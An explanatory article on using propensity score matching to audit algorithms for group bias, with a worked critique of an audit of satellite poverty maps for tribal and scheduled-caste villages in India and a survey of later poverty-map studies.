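# Propensity score matching in audits of algorithmic bias

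## How a matched comparison stands in for a counterfactual

Propensity score matching estimates the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. It pairs each treated case with an untreated case that had a similar probability of receiving the treatment, and compares their outcomes. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) introduced the score and tried it on patients with coronary artery disease, some of whom had had bypass surgery and some only drugs. Auditors of algorithms have since adapted the method by replacing the surgery with membership of a social group, and the patient's recovery with the algorithm's output. The group of interest is the one whose handling by the algorithm is in question, and the comparison group is everyone else from whom the auditor may draw a match.

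Suppose a hospital's model offers places on an extra-care programme to 20% of the group of interest and 60% of the comparison group. This gap of 40 percentage points may arise because the model treats similar patients differently, or because the comparison group contains more patients who need the programme, in which case an even-handed model would also produce a gap. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the same ambiguity in lending, where a group that contains more qualified applicants will receive more loans even if no lender discriminates. The auditor wants to know what the model would have done with these same patients had they belonged to the other group.

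### The result nobody observes

Write A = 1 for a member of the group of interest and A = 0 for anyone else. Each case then has two potential results: Y(1), which the algorithm would produce if the case belonged to the group, and Y(0), which it would produce if the case did not. For a member, the auditor sees Y(1) and never sees Y(0), the counterfactual. Rosenbaum and Rubin accordingly treat the estimation of effects as a problem of missing data. The quantity that answers the audit question is the average effect on the group of interest,

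E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1],

which is the mean, over members only, of the difference between the result each of them got and the result each would otherwise have got. (The notation presumes that one can sensibly imagine changing a person's group, which some statisticians dispute.) Textbooks on matching call the quantity the average effect of the treatment on the treated. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, made it a definition of fairness: a decision rule is fair to a group if this average is zero. They set beside it a second definition that averages over the whole population. The two can disagree when membership matters more for the kinds of people common in one group than for those common in the other.

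*Matching Methods*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, splits the raw gap into the part an auditor wants and the part that gets in the way:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

The term in braces is selection bias, the difference the two sets of people would show even if none of them belonged to the group of interest, for example because one set is older or sicker. Random assignment would bring it to zero on average, but no one can randomly assign people to a race or caste. Matching is meant to reduce it by discarding most of the comparison group and keeping the people who resemble members of the group of interest.

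For each member i the auditor finds a similar outsider m(i), the comparator, and uses that person's actual result as if it were the missing Y(0). Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, an audit of poverty maps, call such stand-ins artificial counterfactuals. In an example from Khademi and colleagues, the salary of the most similar man serves as the salary a woman would have earned had she been a man. With n members, the matched gap is

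(1/n) Σ ( Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎ ).

An auditor needs comparators even when they already know the algorithm's errors. Suppose a map overstates the wealth of poor villages in a marginalised community. Kondmann and Zhu point out that the map may overstate the wealth of every poor village, in which case the error has nothing to do with the community. To tell whether the error is specific to the community, the auditor has to compare it with the map's errors for similar villages elsewhere.

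For Y(1) and Y(0) to be well defined, the result for one case must also not depend on which group the other cases belong to. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that competition for resources can violate this condition. A model that scores each patient separately meets it, but a programme that fills fifty places from the top of a ranking does not, because moving one patient up can push another out. When places are scarce, an auditor can therefore compare scores more reliably than who got in.

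### From covariates to a matched gap

*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010), a widely used review, separates the design of a matched study from its analysis. The researcher chooses covariates, forms pairs and checks them before looking at the outcomes, then compares the outcomes. Otherwise, the researcher could easily keep re-matching until the comparison gave the answer they wanted.

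Researchers first choose the covariates, the recorded characteristics other than group membership on which cases can be matched. Stuart advises including any variable related to both the treatment and the outcome, because omitting an important variable causes bias, while including an unnecessary one only slightly reduces precision. Some studies match on 50 or even 100 covariates, and studies that rely on a few convenient demographic ones tend to do badly. The only variables researchers should always exclude are those that the treatment may have affected.

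In a drug study, researchers can easily avoid matching on characteristics the treatment may have affected, because they can use measurements from before the first dose. This is harder in an audit. People belong to a racial group or a caste from birth, so their schooling, address and medical history all come afterwards, and any of these may be a mediator, a characteristic through which membership affects the result. Applied strictly, the rule would leave almost nothing to match on. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by dating the treatment to the moment when a decision maker perceives a person's race. When a prosecutor reads an arrest report, everything in the report counts as earlier than the prosecutor's perception, so the researcher may match on it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure discrimination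 by the police who wrote the report.

Next the auditor needs a definition of similarity. Exact agreement on every covariate is the ideal and quickly becomes impossible. Stuart cites a study from 1947 with 671 treated and 523 untreated people, among whom only 23 pairs agreed on six categorical covariates. A direct distance relaxes the requirement. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two cases, usually after the auditor has divided each covariate by its standard deviation, since otherwise a covariate in dollars would swamp one in years. It has the defect of counting related covariates twice: two people who differ in weight will mostly differ in waist size too. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For cases with covariates xᵢ and xⱼ, Stuart gives it as

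(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ),

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, computed in the comparison group when the target is the effect on the group of interest. It works well with fewer than about eight covariates and less well beyond that.

Rosenbaum and Rubin noticed a problem with rare yes-or-no covariates. If 1% of people have some condition, its variance is about 0.01, and dividing by so small a number makes a mismatch on it count as much as a difference of ten standard deviations on an unrelated covariate. Matching then prioritizes agreement on the rare condition over similarity on everything else.

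The propensity score replaces the list of covariates with one number, the probability of belonging to the group of interest given the covariates:

e(x) = Pr(A = 1 | X = x).

The auditor usually estimates the propensity score, e, by logistic regression of membership on the covariates, and measures the distance between two cases as the difference in their log-odds, log(e/(1 − e)), a scale that spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. Stuart advises judging the score model by how similar the matched groups are, since accurate prediction of membership is not the aim. A model that predicted membership almost perfectly would be a problem, because it would mean that the two groups contain few comparable people.

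In its simplest form, matching then pairs each member with the nearest outsider. If each outsider can be used only once, the pairs depend on the order in which the auditor matches the members. Optimal matching avoids this by choosing all the pairs together to minimise their total distance. If outsiders can be reused, the order doesn't matter and the pairs are closer, but the estimate may depend heavily on a few people. An auditor can also match each member with several outsiders, which makes the average less variable but includes people who are less similar.

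Even the nearest outsider may have a very different propensity score, so a caliper sets the largest distance at which two cases may match. Stuart reports a common choice of 0.25 standard deviations of the log-odds score. In one standard case, a caliper of 0.2 removes 98% of the bias in a normally distributed covariate. Members with no outsider inside the caliper drop out, so the matched gap describes only members with near equivalents outside the group. Losing the others usually skews an audit, since they may well live in the most segregated places and may be the people the audit was meant to protect.

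Before comparing any results, the auditor checks balance, meaning how alike the covariates of the two groups now are. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference for each covariate:

(mean in the group of interest − mean among comparators) / standard deviation in the group of interest,

with the same standard deviation before and after matching, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the means. Stuart passes on a guideline of less than 0.25 in absolute value, with the ratio of the two groups' variances between 0.5 and 2. *Matching Methods* asks for less than 0.1. Squares and products of covariates deserve the same check, because two groups can have the same average age and quite different numbers of very old people. Significance tests are a poor substitute. They become less sensitive as the sample shrinks, so throwing away cases at random would appear to improve the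 balance. If a covariate remains out of line, the auditor revises the score model and matches again, which is harmless so long as the results are still out of sight.

The last step is to calculate the matched gap, which is the average difference between members and comparators. A regression on the matched sample can remove the small imbalances that remain. Khademi and colleagues combine matching with regression, and their estimate converges on the right answer if either the matching model or the regression model is correct.

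### Why one number can replace a list of covariates

It is not obvious that two people with the same propensity score make a fair comparison, since very different people can have the same score. Rosenbaum and Rubin's central theorem is that, among cases with the same score, the covariates are independent of group membership:

X ⊥ A | e(X).

By the definition of the score, among people with a score of 0.25, a quarter of those with any given combination of covariates belong to the group of interest. If these people consist of 40 young people from the countryside and 80 older people from the city, then 10 of the young and 20 of the older people are members, while 30 and 60 are not. One third of the members are young and rural, and so are one third of the non-members. In general, given the score, the probability of membership is e(X) whatever the covariates are, so the covariates carry no further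 information about membership. Because independence is symmetric, membership also carries no further information about the covariates, which therefore have the same distribution among members and non-members with the same score.

A second theorem establishes that if group membership is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same covariates, it is also unrelated to them among people with the same score. The difference in mean outcomes at a given score is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect at that score. Rosenbaum and Rubin also show that the propensity score is the coarsest summary of the covariates with the balancing property, and that any finer summary has it too. An auditor can therefore require both members of a pair to be the same sex, for example, and match on the score within each sex.

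The theorem balances groups, so two matched individuals can still differ. If one member and one outsider are drawn at random from the 120 people above, the chance is four in nine that one will be a young country dweller and the other an older city dweller. Those two have equal propensity scores but very different covariates. Over many pairs such mismatches cancel, because they occur equally often in both directions, which is why Stuart describes pooling the matched cases as the more common practice. Because any one pair may be mismatched, a single pair from a propensity-score audit is weak evidence about the two people in it. An auditor who wants to show a court two similar applicants who received different scores from the algorithm needs pairs that agree on the covariates themselves.

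The theorem also assumes that the true score is known and that matches on it are exact, but an auditor has to estimate the score and accept approximate matches. Rosenbaum and Rubin report a simulation with 50 treated cases whose covariates differed from those of the untreated by one standard deviation before matching. Matching on an estimated score removed 67% of the bias when the pool of possible comparators was twice the size of the treated group, and 90% when it was four times the size. Matching on the true score gave similar results, 69% and 89%. The size of the pool mattered more than whether the score was estimated, so the method is better suited to audits of a small minority with a large comparison group.

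### Conditional independence and overlap

For the matched gap to equal the average effect, two assumptions have to hold. Conditional independence requires that, among cases with the same covariates, group membership be unrelated to the potential results:

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ A | X.

Overlap requires that every combination of covariates can occur in both groups:

0 < Pr(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x.

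Rosenbaum and Rubin call these two conditions together strong ignorability. Estimating the effect on the group of interest requires only that, given the covariates, Y(0) is independent of group membership and the probability of membership is below 1.

Gaebler and colleagues describe a case in which conditional independence fails. Prosecutors read witness statements before deciding whether to charge someone, but the researcher's files omit them. If statements are available more often in cases with white suspects, then suspects of different races with identical files will differ, on average, in something that affected the decision, and the gap between matched suspects will include the effect of the missing statements. A failure of overlap is easier to see. If every patient from one district belongs to the group of interest, the propensity score there is 1, and the district has no patients outside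 the group whose results could stand in for theirs.

An auditor can check for this second failure by plotting the propensity scores of the two groups and looking for ranges where one group has no members. Stuart counts this check among the advantages of matching over regression. The usual regression diagnostics don't include it, so a regression will extrapolate into those ranges without warning.

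Conditional independence cannot be checked in a comparable way, because it concerns the Y(0) of people for whom only Y(1) was observed. More data of the same kind will not supply the missing outcomes. Stuart notes that matching on recorded covariates also matches, in part, on unrecorded ones correlated with them, so the remaining concern is unrecorded covariates unrelated to the recorded ones. An auditor can also test how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the finding. Khademi and colleagues suppose that such a factor makes the odds of membership differ by a factor Γ between two matched people, raise Γ step by step from 1, and note the value at which the finding stops being statistically significant. A large value is reassuring, though it does not show that no such factor exists. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes a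 range for a counterfactual quantity instead of a single value, because even a correct causal diagram is often not enough to determine the quantity from observational data.

### When the result is a computation

Everything so far applies equally to a study of surgeons or prosecutors, but in an audit of an algorithm the result is a computed function f of recorded inputs Z. If group membership is not among those inputs and the auditor matches each member of the group to an outsider with exactly the same inputs z, then Yᵢ = f(z) and Yₘ₍ᵢ₎ = f(z), so their difference is zero in every pair, whatever f is. This includes an f that lowers the scores of people in a neighbourhood where only the group of interest lives, although overlap would then fail and there would be no pairs to form.

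The conditional independence assumption cannot be checked in a study of prosecutors, but it holds automatically in this case because Y(0) is the same for everyone with the same inputs. The auditor has therefore met the statistical requirement but learned nothing about the model beyond what its list of inputs already showed. Finding a gap in such an audit is no more informative, because the gap can come only from inexact matching, such as treating two patients on either side of a cut-off as close enough, or from an input that the auditor did not have.

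The hospital example at the beginning of this section shows how much the result of a matched comparison depends on the choice of covariates. Suppose each group has 100 patients and the model offers a place to everyone whose past medical spending was high.

| | Ill, high spending | Ill, low spending | Not ill, low spending | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of interest | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
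| Comparison group | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The two groups show no gap when matched on spending, the model's only input, but a large one when matched on illness. Among the ill, 25% of the group of interest get a place, against 75% of the comparison group. Nobody else gets one. Averaged over all members, ill or not, the gap after matching on illness is 40 points. This equals the raw gap because the two groups are equally ill, which leaves no difference in need to adjust for. Both matched results are correct, since one measures the gap between people with the same spending and the other the gap between people with the same level of illness.

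Matching on the model's inputs tests whether the model uses group membership directly. A model that does not satisfies fairness through unawareness, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines as not taking the protected attribute as an input. The test misses harm that comes through the inputs. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. Their other example is the Duke Power Company, which from 1955 required a high school diploma for promotion, making most advancement much harder for its Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement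 unlawful. Controlling for the diploma would have shrunk the racial gap in the data and hidden the requirement's effect on Black employees. Jung and colleagues, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres, call this problem included-variable bias.

Stuart gives the usual advice on matching, which is to add covariates freely to avoid leaving out something important, but in an audit each added input pushes the matched gap closer to zero. A long list of covariates, which is a sign of care in medicine, can therefore explain away the disparity an audit is meant to measure.

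Matching on inputs can reveal a disparity if the auditor knows who was ill and compares errors instead of scores. Two people with identical inputs get identical predictions, so any difference in their errors must come from a difference in their actual outcomes. Among the low spenders in the table, 75% of the group of interest are ill, against 50% of the comparison group. The model gives them all the same prediction, so it overlooks more illness in the group of interest.

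Matching on true need or outcome instead tests whether people who are alike in what the algorithm is supposed to detect get the same result. Jung and colleagues come close to this with risk-adjusted regression. They first estimate each person's risk from all available information, including group membership, and then compare decisions among people of equal estimated risk, so that a covariate counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. They applied the method to police officers' search decisions in 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011, with risk defined as the chance of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal estimated risk, and the disparities were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every available covariate.

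The approach has two limits. First, outcomes are often recorded only for some people. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, calls this the problem of selective labels. A bank, for example, learns who repays only among those to whom it lent. Second, two borrowers who both repaid may have had very different chances of doing so, and a model may have been right to score them differently. Matching on recorded outcomes can therefore show a gap where matching on risk would show none.

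The remaining option is to match on a few factors that someone has judged legitimate. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) were motivated by the Apple Card, a credit card whose lender came under suspicion in 2019 after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a credit limit ten times that of his wife, despite similar finances. Their method selects a small set of "fair" features, such as assets and credit score, predicts the favourable outcome from these alone, and matches people across groups on the prediction. This prediction estimates the chance of the outcome, whereas a propensity score estimates the chance of belonging to the group. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the features involves judgement. Matching on credit scores means accepting that group differences in those scores reflect effort or choice, and a critic who thinks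 they reflect past exclusion will reject the comparison even if the matched groups are well balanced.

Such an audit tests a fairness metric called conditional demographic parity, which requires results to be independent of group membership once certain attributes are fixed. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the example of a pay gap between men and women that a company says disappears after controlling for performance reviews, which leaves the question of why the reviews differ. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of attributes has to be justified by law or knowledge of the field, not by mathematics, and that the attributes may themselves reflect past unfairness. An auditor can at least keep the audit's results from influencing the choice. For audits of insurance prices, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) has the auditor name the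 risk factors that the regulator accepts as actuarially justified, and write down the reasons, before examining any data.

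## Indian villages: poverty maps made from night-time light

Governments increasingly use maps that predict poverty from satellite images to decide where to send aid. Togo, for example, used satellite images and mobile phone records to choose who received Covid-19 relief. Household surveys are expensive and miss most places, so a statistical model learns how images relate to poverty where surveys exist and then estimates poverty elsewhere. Kondmann and Zhu did what they believed to be the first fairness audit of such maps. They asked whether maps of rural India err differently for the villages of two disadvantaged communities, the scheduled castes and the scheduled tribes.

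The scheduled castes are groups that higher castes once treated as "untouchable", with restricted access to education and public buildings. The scheduled tribes are indigenous communities, many of them in remote, hilly or forested areas. In *The Enclave Penalty*, a study of village electricity supply, Azam (2026) calculates that 66% of rural tribal people live in villages where they form the majority, compared with 19% of scheduled-caste people, who mostly live as minorities in mixed villages.

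### Predicting poverty from light

The audit covers 525,255 villages, nearly all of India's. The data come from SHRUG, an open collection of Indian census and satellite records that Asher, Lunt and colleagues (2021) describe in *Development Research at High Geographic Resolution*. In the average village 35% of households are poor, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The electricity variable equals one if every household has power for all purposes, and zero otherwise. It equals one in 60% of villages, but electricity records exist for only about 70% of villages. Night-time brightness comes from DMSP, an older American satellite programme that measures light on a scale from 0 to 63 in cells about a kilometre wide. The average village scores 3.4, and more than a quarter score zero.

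Kondmann and Zhu fitted two models. The first is a linear regression:

predicted rate = β₀ + β₁ log(light) + β₂ latitude + β₃ longitude.

The second model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that repeatedly split the villages by light, latitude or longitude. Neither model receives information about caste or tribe. Neighbouring villages are often nearly identical, so a model tested on villages near its training villages would seem more accurate than it is. To prevent this, Kondmann and Zhu drew whole states at random for training until those states held more than two thirds of the population. The training set covered 20 of India's 36 states and territories, with about 386,000 villages, and they ran the audit on the rest.

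The maps were not very accurate. With light alone, the models explained 11% to 12% of the variation in poverty between test villages (an R² of 0.11 to 0.12). Adding the coordinates raised R² to 0.19 for the regression and 0.32 for the forest. For electricity the figures were 0.36 and 0.25. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports R² values between 0.56 and 0.76 in eight recent papers that predict household wealth from satellite images.

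Part of the shortfall comes from the task, since Kondmann and Zhu predicted wealth for single villages, while earlier work typically averaged over squares of 10 km by 10 km. They also left out cities. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, studied ten countries, including India, and found that such maps rank places much less accurately within rural or urban areas than across a whole country, because much of their accuracy comes from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. Night light is also a poor guide to the poorest places. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), which maps wealth across Africa, notes that lights there are dim and vary little. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who compared three generations of sensors over rural China, describe the value of night light in thinly settled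 areas as uncertain. An aid agency today would probably use a better map than either of these, and its errors might follow a different pattern.

### A comparator for each village

For each test village with an above-median share of tribal residents, Kondmann and Zhu looked for the most similar village below the median. They did the same separately for castes. They measured similarity by latitude, longitude, poverty, electrification and population, and matched with replacement, so one below-median village could match many above-median ones.

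They describe the method as inspired by propensity score matching, but they estimated no propensity score. They matched directly on distance, so they could not rely on Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem that matching on equal scores balances the covariates. The quality of the comparison therefore depends on how close the pairs are.

The outcome is the prediction error, the predicted poverty rate minus the recorded one. The maps' low accuracy shows why Kondmann and Zhu compared these errors with those of comparators rather than with zero. A least-squares model with an R² of 0.19 captures, on average, only about 19% of a village's distance from the mean. A village with 55% poverty, 20 points above average, would get a prediction of roughly 39%, an error of −16 points, regardless of who lived there. A community concentrated in poor villages would therefore show a large average error even if the map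 treated all equally poor villages alike. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) makes the same point about prediction models in general.

For a village i and its comparator m(i), with predictions ŷ and recorded rates y, the difference in errors is

(ŷᵢ − ŷₘ₍ᵢ₎) − (yᵢ − yₘ₍ᵢ₎).

If the two villages are equally poor, the second bracket is zero. If they are also in the same place, the predictions can differ only because of light, the one remaining input. An audit that matched on light as well would have found no gap, whatever the model. By leaving light free, Kondmann and Zhu in effect tested whether the villages of a community give off more or less light than equally poor villages nearby, with the difference converted into points of predicted poverty. (Poverty may itself be a product of how India has treated these communities, and the audit sets that question aside.)

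### The eight estimates

The table gives each matched gap in percentage points. A positive gap means the prediction is too high relative to comparators. Each standard error is the gap divided by its published t-statistic.

| Predicted variable and model | Tribes: gap | t | Implied standard error | Castes: gap | t | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, linear regression | +1.09 | 18.8 | 0.058 | −0.30 | 42.9 | 0.007 |
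| Poverty, random forest | +1.21 | 27.3 | 0.044 | −0.40 | 80.6 | 0.005 |
| Electricity, linear regression | −1.27 | 48.9 | 0.026 | +0.27 | 3.9 | 0.069 |
| Electricity, random forest | −0.90 | 18.3 | 0.049 | +0.14 | 65.5 | 0.002 |

Relative to comparison villages, the maps overstate poverty in tribal villages and understate it in caste villages. A programme that sent aid to the poorest villages on the map would slightly favour tribal villages and miss some caste villages. Kondmann and Zhu call a gap of one percentage point notable given an average poverty rate of 35%, but it is small compared with the regression's typical error for a single village, which is about 20 points based on their figures.

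The eight estimates are not fully independent. Those for poverty and electrification both reflect the fact that tribal villages are darker than their comparators and caste villages slightly brighter. Their signs are opposite because more light lowers predicted poverty and raises predicted electrification. Kondmann and Zhu take the agreement between the two models as a sign that the problem lies in the data and would persist with a different algorithm. That is reasonable, but both models used the same inputs, so a bad match or a wrong poverty figure would also affect both.

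To explain the tribal result, Kondmann and Zhu suggest that governments invest less in infrastructure and electricity in tribal villages, which makes them darker than other equally poor villages. For the caste result, they suggest that light spills over from richer, more populous neighbours, because the old sensors cannot cleanly separate adjacent cells. They say they cannot distinguish discrimination in public spending from cultural differences or other causes.

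Azam's study supports the first explanation. It uses a newer sensor and measures the share of nights on which a village shows any detectable light, which depends less on income than brightness does. When Azam compared villages within the same district in 2012, adjusting only for population and area, this share was 18.6 percentage points lower in an entirely tribal village than in one with no tribal or caste residents. Adjusting for terrain, forest, roads and distance to towns reduced the gap to 10.9 points, and adding controls for building density, schools, health centres and ration shops reduced it to 9.3. Caste villages showed no comparable gap. Azam argues that electricity companies ration supply to tribal villages because they can cut one off without cutting off anyone else, though the study can't fully rule out lower demand.

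These controls remove half of the tribal deficit in Azam's data, and Kondmann and Zhu matched on none of them. Some of their 1.09 points may therefore be due to hills and forests. This doesn't affect whether the map misjudges tribal villages, but it weakens the inference about public investment.

The spillover explanation does not fit the design well. If the matching worked, each caste village was compared with a nearby village of similar size, so light from the same neighbours should reach both. Blurring between nearby places would also tend to hide real differences, so it may have made the tribal gap look smaller than it is.

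### Who was matched with whom

More than half of all villages have no tribal residents, so the median tribal share is zero and an "above-median" village is one with any tribal residents. The audit therefore groups a village that is 2% tribal with one that is 98% tribal. Azam's results suggest that this matters a great deal. Compared with villages less than 30% tribal, those between 30% and 50% had 1.3 points fewer lit nights in 2012, and those at least 90% tribal had 9.9 points fewer. The average of 1.09 points could easily combine almost no error in mixed villages with a much larger error in tribal enclaves. The cut-off for castes, a share of 12%, has a different defect, because it separates villages at 11% from those at 13%. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that the caste gaps are smaller because most villages have some caste members.

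The tribal cut-off also leaves few comparison villages where tribes are concentrated. In some states tribal people are more than 95% of the population, so villages with no tribal residents must be rare there. The nearest one may be far away. It may also be used in many pairs, in which case the pairs are not independent and an ordinary t-test is invalid.

Kondmann and Zhu describe the matched villages as virtually identical on the five variables, but they report no balance table and set no caliper. They also don't state how they put the variables on a common scale. Without rescaling, population would almost entirely determine the match.

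Even a close match can leave some difference in poverty, which enters the second bracket of the formula above. If the caste villages were on average 0.3 points poorer than their comparators and the model's estimates did not reflect this, that alone would produce the whole gap of −0.30. A standard balance check would have passed such a difference. With a standard deviation of 22 points, it is a standardised mean difference of 0.014, far below the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 that textbooks recommend. The tribal result is more robust. Comparators from a better-off group tend to be slightly better off than the villages they are matched to, which would lower the estimated tribal gap, but the estimate is still above zero.

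The poverty figures are from 2011–12 but the electricity figures are from 2001, so the audit of the poverty map pairs villages that were equally electrified a decade earlier. If caste or tribal villages got electricity more slowly over that decade, the paired villages were no longer equally electrified when the satellite recorded the light.

### A poverty rate estimated from assets

The recorded poverty rates are themselves predictions. India's 2012 census of assets did not record household consumption. Asher and colleagues used a 2011–12 national survey that recorded both assets and consumption to estimate how consumption depends on assets such as rooms, roofing, vehicles and phones, then applied the equation to every household in the census. Kondmann and Zhu's poverty rate is the share of a village's households whose estimated consumption falls below the poverty line.

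The equation assumes that the same possessions imply the same consumption everywhere. If tribal households consume less than other households with the same possessions, their villages are poorer than the record shows and may be darker for that reason. The map's higher poverty prediction would then be closer to the truth than the recorded figure, but the audit would count the difference as bias. The equation also assigns the same minimum consumption to every household with none of the listed possessions, so matching on recorded poverty can't distinguish the very poor from the destitute.

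Asher and colleagues published 1,000 re-estimates of each village's consumption, made by resampling the survey households, so that other researchers could account for this uncertainty in their own results. Kondmann and Zhu report only t-tests on the errors, which treat the poverty rates as known.

### Implausible t-statistics

The published t-statistics are doubtful. Both poverty columns list 78,990 observations, yet the implied standard error for tribes is about eight times that for castes in the regression and nine times in the forest. For electricity in caste villages, the standard error from the forest is 1/32 of that from the regression, though both use the same villages. The electricity columns list 96,272 observations, although matching on both variables should leave the same villages in the electricity and poverty columns.

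The summary statistics allow a rough check. A regression with an R² of 0.19, applied to rates with a standard deviation of 22 points, leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 20 points. An unpaired t-test would have a standard error of about 0.10 points with 78,990 villages in each group, or about 0.14 if 78,990 is the total. The tribal gap of 1.09 is therefore 8 to 11 standard errors from zero, and the caste gap of 0.30 is 2 to 3, compared with a published value of 43 for the caste gap. A paired test could be more precise, but Kondmann and Zhu report nearly identical results from a Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the pairing. Reused comparators and the similarity of neighbouring villages would increase the true uncertainty further. The tribal gap would probably remain statistically significant, but the caste gap might not.

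### Matching on location

The matching has to account for location. In Asher and colleagues' data, differences between states account for 32% of the variation in village consumption, differences between districts for 45% and differences between subdistricts for 53%. The test states were also absent from the models' training data, so the predictions may be off across a whole state. An audit that ignored location would attribute such an error to whichever community was concentrated in that state.

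Including latitude and longitude in the matching distance accounts for location only crudely. Two villages on either side of a state border can be 5 km apart but get power from different electricity companies, and matching them adds the difference between the two states' errors to the measured gap. Azam avoids this by comparing villages only within a district.

Davis, Neelon and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity score matching for multilevel spatial data*, offer another solution, for areas too small to supply their own matches. They studied whether Black American veterans with diabetes received specialty care as often as white veterans. Their model of the propensity score e, for patient j in county i with covariates x, includes a term for the county:

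log( e / (1 − e) ) = xᵢⱼᵀβ + φᵢ.

The term φᵢ stands for everything unrecorded about a county that is related to race. The model pulls each county's term towards those of its neighbours, so estimates for counties with few patients draw on data from nearby counties. Davis and colleagues then matched without replacement, within a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the log-odds score. In the unadjusted figures, Black veterans appeared to receive more specialty care than white veterans. Matching on patients' characteristics reversed this, and adding location made the disparity larger. In simulations with an unrecorded geographic factor, leaving location out increased the bias.

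They note that location can be a common cause of group membership and outcome or a mediator between them, and that the statistics are much the same either way if the aim is to estimate the direct effect. For the Indian maps, including district in a propensity score would keep comparisons mostly local without equating a degree of longitude with some amount of poverty. But it could not provide comparison villages in districts where every village has tribal residents.

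### Later audits of satellite poverty maps

Later studies have confirmed that the maps make poor places look richer than they are. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) found the pattern across regions and tested a statistical correction, which reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 100-point wealth index. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) found that models in East Africa overestimate welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimate it in rich and urban ones. Models that take spatial relationships into account were more accurate overall but hardly improved in the areas where the maps had been worst. Correcting this tendency would help a community that lives mostly in poor places, but it would not remove any gap in estimated wealth between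 equally poor villages, which is what Kondmann and Zhu looked for.

Aiken and colleagues separated general from specific errors without matching. They simulated aid programmes for the poorest 20% of regions in each of ten countries, first using satellite predictions and then using the true wealth figures with enough random noise to make the errors as large as the map's. In eight countries, including India, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less aid under the satellite maps than they would have under the true figures. Random noise alone could explain this bias, since it also made rural areas look relatively richer, usually by more than the maps did. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received too much aid under the maps, which is the opposite of the effect of noise. The researchers attribute this to maps that associate built-up land with wealth and so miss the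 urban poor.

Shifting the predictions for urban and rural areas to the correct averages often helped repair the maps when the researchers knew which areas were urban, but not when they had to predict that from the images too. A similar repair for tribal villages would need an up-to-date record of where tribal people live.

Some differences in accuracy come from the survey data. In *Equitable AI*, Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on male-headed and female-headed households in Ghana and obtained an R² of 0.85 for male-headed households and 0.75 for female-headed ones. Only a third of the surveyed households had female heads. When Goodman and colleagues randomly dropped male-headed households until the two groups were the same size, the difference in accuracy shrank by about half.

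A small community can also be at a disadvantage because its villages differ from those around them. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) compared places in Sri Lanka with their eight nearest neighbours. The prediction error rose, though not steadily, from just over 0.5 among places that resembled their neighbours to about 0.8 among those that differed most. An isolated tribal village in a better-off district would belong to the latter group, and an audit of average errors would miss these larger errors if predictions were too high as often as they were too low.

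Even the best current maps leave much uncertainty about individual places. Pettersson and colleagues' model has an R² of 0.75 across Africa, but the ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time are typically 28.7 points wide on a 100-point wealth index. When they used the model's single best estimates to find neighbourhoods below a poverty line, they missed 20% of the poor ones. They propose relying on the map where the range lies clearly on one side of the line, sending surveyors where it does not, and capping the share of eligible neighbourhoods that miss out. The cap applies to the average over all eligible neighbourhoods, so it could be met even if one community's villages were left out far more often than the rest.

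## Matching with replacement: one comparator in many pairs

The village audit matched with replacement, so one village without tribal residents could be the comparator for many tribal villages. An auditor can instead use each comparator only once, as a study of opioid risk in a hospital did. This restriction does little harm when similar outsiders are plentiful. When they are scarce, the first matches use up the good comparators, and the remaining members get worse matches or none.

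Stuart considers reuse particularly helpful in that situation, because an outsider who resembles many members can be matched to each of them. But the estimate then relies on fewer people, and pairs that share an outsider are not independent observations.

Even when a minority is small overall, its members can outnumber outsiders at certain values of the covariates. Among people with propensity score e, there are e/(1 − e) members for every outsider. That ratio is 0.25 at a score of 0.2, 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. If members are matched to outsiders with about the same score, the ratio is also the average number of pairs in which each outsider appears. A related method, weighting by the odds, skips the pairing and gives each outsider the weight e/(1 − e). Stuart warns that extreme weights can make the variance of an estimate very large. Heavy reuse of outsiders has the same effect.

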